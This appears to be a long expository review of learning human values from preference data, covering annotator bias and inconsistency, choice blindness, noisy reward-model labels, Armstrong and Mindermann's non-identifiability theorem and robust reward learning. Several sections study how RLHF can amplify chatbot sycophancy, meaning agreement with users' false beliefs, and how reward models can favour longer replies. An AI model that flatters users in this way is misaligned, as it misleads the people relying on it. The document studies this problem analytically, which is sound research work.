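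Asking for choices instead of amounts may not reduce the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, such as conjoint analysis, overestimated actual payments by more than direct questions did. This weakens one reason for trusting Ana's choices over her stated weights, since her choices were hypothetical too. The bias also doesn't always run in the same direction. In Brownstone and Small's review of toll roads, drivers' hypothetical answers implied a lower value of time than their actual lane choices did.

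### The annotator's state

Annotators may judge differently when they are tired or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people who spend their days reading about violence or abuse may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If difficult working conditions affected many annotators this way, a designer would mistake the effect of those conditions for a general preference about how chatbots should talk.

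Suppose annotators make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance that they pick the more comforting reply by 15 percentage points. Overall, they will pick the more comforting reply 0.20 × 15, or 3, percentage points more often.

Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If annotators work in groups of n, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of annotators divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure, though no larger.

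These figures are illustrations, and there is no direct evidence yet that strain has affected RLHF labels. The evidence of psychological harm comes mainly from content moderators, who review disturbing material, and it is unclear how many of them also compare chatbot replies. Companies could test the hypothesis against their own records. If it is right, an annotator's preference for validating replies should grow with exposure to distressing material, and the effect on trained chatbots should be strongest for prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. A chatbot's warmth alone would be weak evidence, because its developer may have intended it.

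### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts for which the same person had given scores, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

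The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a check with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% were inconsistent. Some inconsistencies may be reasonable, since two replies to the same prompt can deserve different scores, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller pool had identical replies.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves thought one prompt was worse. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps on its students. Someone who scores the second 20 points higher is making a sensible distinction, but the 36% figure includes it as an inconsistency. The researchers then applied a stricter test, counting only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts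 and more than 15 points in the wrong direction between the others, which left 78 cases, or 12%.

Wording seems to have strongly affected the scores for some pairs of equivalent prompts. Two prompts were requests for ways to manipulate a nuclear reactor while bypassing its safety systems. About 24% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart, and one gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second. For a pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, the share was 5%. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and an annotator could disagree. The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power, which may sound more innocent, but that difference hardly justifies a gap of 100 points.

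The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Explanation | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
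| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

The sorting is an interpretation, because nobody can tell from two scores what an annotator was thinking. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely because its content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so unsurprisingly they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category. They also examined only cases with large gaps, so the 57% is not the share of all ratings given without an opinion. Someone who doesn't care how they score "Hi there!" may still have firm views about things that matter.

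Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to show that inconsistency can bias the results. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same annotator's scores varied within random groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the annotator scored prompts on the same theme no more similarly than prompts picked at random. Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65.

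The 13-point figure comes from this analysis, in which annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure for changed verdicts is also ambiguous. In the simulation described in the appendix, panels of five annotators scored each prompt, and a prompt counted as harmful if at least three scores were above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine these counts, in which case removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. The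 filter also removes half the annotators, not just a few careless ones, and verdicts on prompts with scores near 50 can change whenever the panel does.

More basically, the ratio cannot distinguish an unstable annotator from a discerning one. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 gets a lower ratio than someone who reads each request closely and finds some alarming and others harmless. The closer reader may also be more permissive, because they do not treat a prompt as dangerous just for mentioning a sensitive topic. Filtering by this measure could then remove a value from the data and leave a stricter standard than the annotators hold. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

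### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, Wu presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected when asking for an explanation. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant wrote an explanation without objecting. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and the rate is close to the 87% found in earlier experiments with photographs of faces.

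From two replies explaining why people call Lucifer the "morning star", a participant chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it described Lucifer as a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate.

Some participants noticed more than their explanations suggest, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if they explicitly said that the reply was not the one they had chosen. Nine people who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. AI raters, with some manual checking, also compared each explanation with the two replies:

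| What the explanation matched | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped reply | 21% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 35.5% |
| Explicit objection to the swap | 9% |

About a third of the explanations therefore still reflected the original choice, even though the screen showed a different reply. This suggests that those participants had reasons for their choices and remembered them. But 42 of the explanations defended a reply the person had rejected, which is a serious problem for anyone who tries to learn what people value from reasons written after a choice.

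The experiment is good evidence that people monitor their own choices poorly, but the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. Annotation platforms do not normally swap people's answers. They would record the participant's original choice, and nothing in the experiment shows that this choice was wrong. A person can compare two replies carefully, pick the better one and then pay little attention to the next page. Someone who found the replies nearly equal may not have cared enough to object. To test whether the choices are stable, researchers would have to ask the same people again.

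Wu also cites studies in which accepting a swap changed people's later preferences. Participants later favoured faces they had first rejected, and their voting intentions shifted after researchers reversed their political answers. If the same happens with chatbot replies, a careless follow-up question could change the preference the designer is trying to measure.

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. He trained models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in up to half of the comparisons. For a small model, the average gap in score between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one it halved at 33%. The small model's accuracy on untouched test comparisons changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped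 and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Wu warns that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why the two measures differ. If a better reply wins 73% of comparisons, swapping 20% of the labels at random lowers its win rate to 64%. Its apparent lead falls from 1 to about 0.57, but it stays ahead. Random swaps therefore act much like a lower β, and accuracy stays high because most replies keep their order. If half the labels are swapped, they contain no information about which reply is better. When Wu used a model trained on such labels to pick the best of 64 replies, its choices were no better than random, although the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. It also tended to give longer replies higher scores.

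Errors did more damage when they fell on the closest comparisons. With 30% of labels swapped, the small model reversed 40% of its rankings if the swaps were in the closest pairs, but 23% if they were in the clearest ones. Wu suggests that choice blindness is most common in close pairs. But his evidence comes from AI judges, which were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their initial preference was weak. The human experiment also doesn't estimate how many labels in real datasets are wrong, so we can't tell from it which of these levels of damage to expect.

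### How training can enlarge a slant

A consistent bias in the labels can grow when developers train a chatbot on scores derived from them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes this effect mathematically for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

Suppose annotators pick the agreeing reply over an equally good one that corrects the user 53% of the time. The reward model then gives agreement a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. The standard formula for the ideal result of training the chatbot is

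New probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and λ is the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.12/λ). If the original chatbot agreed with a false belief 30% of the time, it will agree about 33% of the time with λ at 1, and 59% with λ at 0.1. The annotators' slant is the same in both cases, but a weaker penalty lets training exploit it further.

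The effect also depends on how often the original chatbot agreed. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same slant with λ at 0.1 would raise this to about 3%. A chatbot that already gives the right answer confidently produces few agreeing replies for training to favour.

Whether the reward model favours agreement depends on both how often annotators prefer it and how strongly they prefer each reply. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs, each with an agreeing reply and a correcting one. In nine pairs, annotators choose agreement 60% of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correction 99% of the time. The average log-odds slightly favour correction, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly, the sign of this average determines which kind of reply gets the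 higher average score. Training moves the chatbot in the same direction when the penalty for departing from the original model is strong, but when the penalty is weak, a few replies with very high scores can reverse that direction.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took a set of prompts containing a factual mistake and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the claim that optimisation amplifies any bias in the scores. It does not show that annotators caused the bias, since a reward model may also favour a false reply because it fails to detect the error.

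Evidence from human comparisons suggests that the slant is usually small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far replies agreed with the user in three datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
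| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Agreement is often the right response, and much of the difference came from cases where the user had made a valid claim. But results also varied widely between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the ordinary users who vote in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Annotators for Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, preferred the more agreeable reply 2.3 points less often. The two groups saw different prompts and had different tasks, so it is hard to say how much of this contrast comes from differences between the people.

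Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model trained mostly on valid user claims may learn that agreement in general is good, and then reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The error would then come from how the reward model generalises, not from a mistake by the annotators.

Measuring how much training contributes is also difficult. Researchers often count how many times a chatbot changes its answer after a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this mixes up the effect of the user's claim with how firmly the chatbot held its original answer. In the 13 models it examined, training after the initial stage changed the firmness of answers far more than it changed the effect of the user's claim. A chatbot can also become more agreeable without new preference data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile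 of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about 7 percentage points.

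## Why answers alone cannot separate values from bias

When Ana's assistant worked out weights of 60 and 40 from her choices, it assumed that only rent and commuting time affected them. But people sometimes favour an option because of where it appears. Suppose the option listed first gains a bonus b, which adds to its lead in value, and the assistant always listed the saving on rent first. With β at 1, Ana's two answers give these equations:

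2r + b − 3c = 0

r + b − c = 0.5

As before, r is how much she values €100 off the rent, and c is how much she values 10 minutes off her commute. The first equation comes from her choosing to save €200 and to save 30 minutes equally often, and the second from her choosing €100 over 10 minutes 62% of the time.

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. With no bonus, r is 1.5 and c is 1, as the assistant thought. With a bonus of 0.5, r and c are both 0.5, and Ana cares equally about €100 and 10 minutes. Any value of c gives an exact fit if r = 2c − 0.5 and b = 1 − c:

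| Bonus b | r | c | Weights for rent and commuting | Better flat for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 3 | 1.75 | 63 and 37 | Distant, by 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60 and 40 | Near, by 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 and 50 | Near, by 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 and 100 | Near, by 0.5 |

The last column compares the two flats from the earlier example, where the distant one saves her €120 and the near one saves her 20 minutes.

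Asking the same two questions a million times would only confirm the 50% and the 62%, but a new question could help. If the assistant offers €100 against 10 minutes again but lists the commute first, Ana will take the money 62% of the time if there is no bonus and 38% if the bonus is 0.5. This test assumes that the bonus is the same in every question and that a flat's place on the list is unrelated to how good it is for her.

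Without the first assumption, each question can have its own bonus, so any weights fit. Ana's stated 80 and 20 would fit her choices perfectly with r = 0.8, c = 0.2, and bonuses of −1 in the first question and −0.1 in the second.

The second assumption seems obvious in the flat example, because nobody wants a flat for being first on a list. It is less obvious when the bonus goes to the longer of two chatbot replies, since annotators might value length or be misled by it. The formula is the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from the annotators' comparisons which is true.

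### Any value function fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and mistakes. When the behaviour is answering questions, the planner is the respondent model.

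The person's policy, π, specifies what they would do in every situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, to separate this problem from any shortage of data. Under this assumption, Ana's assistant would know how she would answer every question in every wording and order, but would still have to work out what she values.

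They prove in one line that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. In Ana's case, this planner implies that she would give exactly these answers no matter what she wanted. That is implausible, but none of her answers contradicts it.

Some older ambiguities in learning values are less serious. For instance, the overall level of the values doesn't affect the choice between flats. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Adding environments doesn't help separate values from bias, because π already covers all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

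The ambiguity can be very costly for an assistant that acts on what it has learned. Its regret is the value it loses compared with the best plan available. If any reward function might be the true one, then whatever plan the assistant follows,

largest possible regret of this plan ≥ ½ × largest possible regret of any plan

Suppose there are two flats, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ana. If the assistant picks the first flat, its regret could be as high as 2, because that flat may be worth −1 and the other 1. If it tosses a coin, its worst-case expected regret is 1, and no method can do better with two flats.

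Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. A referee for the machine learning conference NIPS, whose report was published with the paper in 2018, noted that the planner plays the same part in the argument as the corruption does in the earlier proof. The referee thought Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was showing that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

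### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists can also always invent another theory that fits the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up the paper, gives the example of tiny invisible angels that push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but we reject the angels because they complicate the theory for no benefit. This is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data. It seems likely to help with Ana too, since the claim that she would give the same answers whatever she wanted looks as contrived as the angels.

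To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

| What the person values | How the person acts | What this implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every reward is zero | Follows π whatever the reward | She wants nothing and would answer this way regardless |
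| Doing what π prescribes: a reward of 1 for that and 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Not doing what π prescribes: a reward of −1 for that and 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wants to do anything else and fails every time |

All three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as a pair that fits can be. In any pair that fits, applying p to R gives the policy π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code. If the shortest program for Ana's policy were a million bits long and the extra lines took 100 bits, each absurd pair would be at most 1,000,100 bits long, and no pair that fits could be much shorter than a million.

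An assistant that believed the first pair would have no reason to help Ana, while one that believed the second would treat each of her mistakes as something she wanted.

Ruling out these three would still leave a more troubling pair. If a pair (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −R is the reversed reward function and −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. This is because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who pursues R with ordinary human competence therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the reverse but always mistakenly plans as if they wanted R. The second description needs only two more minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

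The Bradley–Terry formula contains the same ambiguity. Ana's choices fit weights of 1.5 and 1 with β at 1 just as well as weights of −1.5 and −1 with β at −1. On the second reading, she likes high rent and long commutes but tends to choose the option she likes less. An assistant using that reading would find her an expensive flat with a long commute. Designers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption about Ana but one that her choices cannot confirm.

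Opposite values can also explain the same act even when nobody is acting against their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She can fold, or call and compare hands. If she wants his money, she may call because the odds favour her. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may call because his confidence suggests that he has the unlikely hand. For this one decision, the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer would need to see how she reached the decision, or make assumptions about her, to tell which reward function is hers.

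*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this matters more for values than for physics. Engineers could use the angel theory in place of general relativity and nothing would go wrong, because both make the same predictions. But two value functions that predict the same behaviour can lead to completely different results when an AI system maximises them. A reader's comment on the post describes a person who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. An AI system might rightly treat the coffee drinking as a mistake. However, the person would probably also keep taking heroin if they tried it, so a system could conclude by similar reasoning that their mistake is not taking heroin.

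### How strong the simplicity argument is

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, given a suitable programming language. They argue only informally that the correct pair, meaning the one that matches human judgements about when people are being rational, is more complex. They think anyone who could define the correct pair formally would already have solved most of the problem.

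Their main argument is that the correct pair contains more information than the policy. It has to produce Ana's behaviour and also specify how far each of her actions falls short of what she values. For example, psychologists found that people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. The correct pair would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only what people pay, not how much of it is a mistake. In the absurd pairs, the size of the mistake is trivial to specify because it is the same in every situation.

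This extra information also seems to depend on who is judging. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to some well-known puzzles about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts values from behaviour and have not found one, which Armstrong and Mindermann treat as evidence, but not proof, that no such rule exists.

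The information argument has a gap. The shortest program for Ana's policy might itself work by storing her values and her biases and combining them. If so, the correct pair would be about as simple as the policy, and the absurd pairs would contain a hidden copy of the correct one. Behaviour that comes from a mind with goals could plausibly have this structure, and the paper doesn't rule it out. Even then, the reversed pair would remain a problem, because it would be only slightly longer than the correct one.

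How much a slight difference in length should count depends on the programming language. In one language, the reversed pair might take ten more bits than the correct pair. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves the initial probability, so the correct pair would start about 1,000 times more likely. But another language could favour the reversed pair by the same amount. Someone could even design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and everything else takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a pair take only short programs, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

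When theories make different predictions, the choice of language for describing them matters less as data accumulate, because the wrong theory eventually makes a bad prediction. Pairs of values and biases that fit the same policy make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the initial advantage that a language gives to one of them.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A designer could penalise slow programs, but a program that follows π regardless of reward runs as fast as π itself. Penalising only complicated values would favour the person who values nothing, and penalising only complicated planners would favour the other two absurd pairs. Requiring values and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd pairs could split the complexity in whatever proportion was required.

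Another NIPS referee objected that researchers already knew reward functions were ambiguous, and that existing methods still perform well enough. This is a good reply if the aim is to copy a skilled driver, because every pair that fits the driver's behavior reproduces the same driving. It is weaker if the aim is to help someone avoid their own mistakes, because which actions count as mistakes depends on the pair.

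People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what a person is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, together with plenty of data, will let a machine judge what people want too.

Ana's case gives some support to that hope. Assuming that a single bonus applied to both of her answers narrowed the possible weights for rent to between 0 and 67 out of 100, and one more question could have settled the matter. The theorem does not rule out this kind of learning, but it implies that the assistant would have learned nothing about her values without some such assumption. It leaves open how many assumptions are needed and how hard they are to find.

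### A biased person who looks unbiased

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, however bizarre. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that a much more ordinary bias can also be impossible to detect from a person's choices.

Suppose Ana is trying out two bus routes to work. Buses are on time 50% of the time on the first route and 25% of the time on the second. She remembers every punctual bus correctly, but she remembers one in five late buses as punctual. Her assistant sees which route she takes each day but not when the bus arrives.

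In Biechy and colleagues' model, u is the chance that a person perceives a success as a success, and v is the chance that they perceive a failure as a success. If the true success rate is μ, the rate they perceive is

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

For Ana, u is 1 and v is 0.2. The first route seems to her to be on time 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, and the second 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 40%.

Ben, unlike Ana, has no bias, and the buses on his two routes really are on time 60% and 40% of the time. If he and Ana start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their first choices have the same probabilities. On either route, Ben is as likely as Ana to think the bus was on time. They then revise their beliefs in the same way, so their second choices have the same probabilities too, and so do all their later choices. The assistant therefore cannot tell from the choices whether its user is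 like Ana or like Ben. If it starts with a 30% estimate that its user is biased, the estimate will still be 30% after ten years.

Biechy and colleagues prove this for people who use Thompson sampling, a rule for balancing learning about the options against getting rewards from them. For each choice, the person draws a random guess at each option's success rate from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. They also simulated 10,000 biased and 10,000 unbiased users making up to 800 choices each. Classifiers trained to tell the two groups apart were right 50% of the time.

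Ana's bias does little harm, because the better route still seems better to her. But if u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, which the researchers also simulated, the first route would seem to be on time 55% of the time and the second 67.5%. She would then prefer the worse route, and an assistant that assumed her choices were unbiased would recommend it.

An assistant that knew how often the buses were late could detect the bias, and in the simulations an observer who saw the true outcomes did detect it. The proof therefore depends on the observer not knowing the facts. Bus companies publish how often their buses are late, but there is no similar record of how good a flat is for the person who lives in it.

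### When a test can expose the bias

An assistant that cannot learn enough by watching can intervene. Biechy and colleagues study this for confirmation bias. In their model, the surer a person is that an option is good, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with this bias can become stuck on a worse option forever. In one simulation with four options, users initially favoured an option with a true success rate of 50%, while the best had a rate of 80%. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on the 50% option. After 1,000 choices, biased users had lost, on average, 17 times as much as unbiased users.

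The researchers' test is to make the favoured option fail many times in a row and see whether the person abandons it. Suppose someone starts with a belief equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person counts five successes in 22 tries, expects a 23% success rate, and will probably switch. A person whose confirmation bias makes them count all 16 failures as successes has 21 in 22, expects 95%, and will probably stay.

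In simulations that began with these beliefs, 16 forced failures were enough for an observer to classify about 95% of users correctly, if both types were equally common. The number proven to be sufficient was much higher, at 260. In a gentler version, the observer never forced a choice and interfered only when the user picked the option being tested. This version took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 failures each instead of 16.

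The test cannot detect some fixed biases. Suppose someone overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so u is below 1 and v is 0. They perceive every forced failure correctly, as their unbiased double does, so the two continue to behave identically however many failures the observer causes.

With v at 0.2, as in Ana's case, the test produces a difference, because she would count about three of the 16 forced failures as successes. She would then expect success about 37% of the time, compared with 23% for someone unbiased. But Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how many failures an observer would need to tell a biased person from an unbiased one, or which interventions would work best. They also leave open whether watching alone can reveal confirmation bias, since their proof that watching fails covers only fixed biases.

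The researchers do not propose using the test on real people as it stands. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away, and the researchers say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They also have not checked whether people behave as the model predicts. Someone who keeps taking a bus after 16 late arrivals may like the driver, or may know that the roadworks end on Friday.

That possibility connects the test to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The policy in their theorem includes what a person would do in every test, so no test can separate values from bias without further assumptions. Biechy and colleagues' test works because they consider only two kinds of user, one unbiased and one with a particular form of confirmation bias. A designer who wants to use such tests must either have good reason to think that real users are one of these two kinds, or learn how people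 err from cases where the right answer is known.

### The same problem in economics

Economists reached a similar conclusion. They often want to infer what people value from a series of choices over time, such as when to replace a car. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this work alongside its machine learning counterpart. Economists usually assume that people choose well given their beliefs, but the choices are still ambiguous because they depend on values, on beliefs about what will happen, and on how much people care about the future. For example, Ana may choose a flat near her office because she hates commuting or because she expects the trains to be late.

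Suppose a person can be in any of 10 situations and has two options in each. Ten numbers fully describe their behaviour, each giving the probability of taking the first option in one situation. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the values, beliefs and concern for the future behind that behaviour, far more than 10 numbers can determine.

A reward function that gives each action the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits the person's choices perfectly. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants to do exactly what she does. But it mixes the value of an action with the value of what the action leads to, so a student who attends dull lectures to get a degree would seem to enjoy lectures. This error affects predictions only when circumstances change. If the university began awarding degrees without lectures, the reward function would predict that the student would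 keep attending.

Economists get around the problem by adding assumptions. Many assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and that one option in each situation has a known value. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, for example, researchers set the value of giving up on a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can produce wrong estimates of people's values even when the model fits their behaviour perfectly.

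Researchers can also assume values and infer beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players, researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the direction of serves to infer what servers believed about their chances. They could infer these beliefs because they had already assumed the values, so a designer who wants to learn values has to assume something else.

Watching people in a second environment can also help. If the consequences of their actions differ enough between the two environments, their choices in both can determine their values up to a constant. This result assumes that people choose according to the same model of rational behaviour in both environments, so it solves the economists' problem but not Armstrong and Mindermann's.

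### Choosing when several value functions fit

Rawat and Rust note that some predictions come out the same under every value function that fits the data. A designer who cannot find the true value function may therefore still be able to make a good decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general method. They call the set of all reward functions consistent with the data the feasible set. Most existing methods pick one member of the set, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action whose worst result across the whole set is least bad:

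best choice = the x that minimises (the largest loss from x over every R in the feasible set)

In one simulated example, a person named Alice places different values on three objects along a road. The task is to estimate how much more she would like a drive that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations and comparisons, narrow it only to between −0.62 and 1.02, so it remains unclear which drive she prefers. The method gives the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could be wrong by up to 1.64.

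The guarantee is as useful as the estimate, because a designer who finds an error of 0.82 too large for the decision at hand knows to collect more feedback before acting. The method can be too cautious, since it gives full weight to the worst possibility, however unlikely. Lazzati and Metelli choose it because they assume no probabilities over the feasible set. A designer with good reason to think some values more likely than others could use that information to do better on average.

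Ana's assistant can use the same method. Suppose it assumes that she does not mind saving money and that the bonus for being listed first is between −0.75 and 0.75. The feasible set then runs from the top row of the first table to the bottom row. If the assistant recommends the near flat, the most she can lose is 0.1, when rent matters most to her. If it recommends the distant flat, she can lose as much as 0.5. So it should recommend the near flat, even though her weight on rent could be anywhere from 0 to 63. If it also assumes that being listed first never counts against an option, the near flat is better under every value function that remains.

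The quality of the feasible set depends on the respondent model behind it. If the true bonus were −2, the distant flat would be better by 0.6, and the assistant's guarantee would be false. If the assistant allowed a separate bonus of any size in each question, every pair of weights would be feasible, and Ana's answers would give it no reason to prefer either flat.

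## Correcting with a model of the bias, assumed or learned

Ana's assistant could narrow down her weights only by assuming something about how she answers, such as a fixed bonus for whatever comes first on a list. Designers can treat other biases the same way if they can write them as formulas. They add the formula to the respondent model, then infer values from answers while accounting for the bias. The formula can come from psychology, or a system can learn it from cases where the designer already knows what people value. Most research on either approach uses people's actions, such as the routes they take, rather than their answers to questions.

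### Impatience and false beliefs

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. Both choices offer an extra $10 for waiting one more day. Someone who discounted the future by the same percentage every day would choose the same way both times.

Hyperbolic discounting accounts for the reversal. A reward r that arrives in d days has a present value of

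value now = r / (1 + k × d)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 0.2, the four options come out as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today | 100 / 1 | 100 |
| $110 tomorrow | 110 / 1.2 | 91.7 |
| $100 in 30 days | 100 / 7 | 14.3 |
| $110 in 31 days | 110 / 7.2 | 15.3 |

The first day of waiting removes 17% of a reward's value, but the thirty-first less than 3%. On the thirtieth day, the person will want the $100 immediately and abandon the choice they made a month earlier.

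An assistant that ignores discounting has to treat one of the two answers as a slip. Suppose β is 0.2 for each dollar of value. If delay made no difference to the person, they would give both answers about 10% of the time. With hyperbolic discounting the figure is 46%, so the answers are 4.4 times as probable if the person has the bias. An assistant that initially thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the bias a probability of 81%. Joint inference extends this calculation to many combinations of values, biases and noise, to measure how well each explains what the person did.

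*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early and influential example that infers preferences from actions. It describes Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would probably have gone to another branch that was closer. Her route makes more sense if she discounts hyperbolically and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

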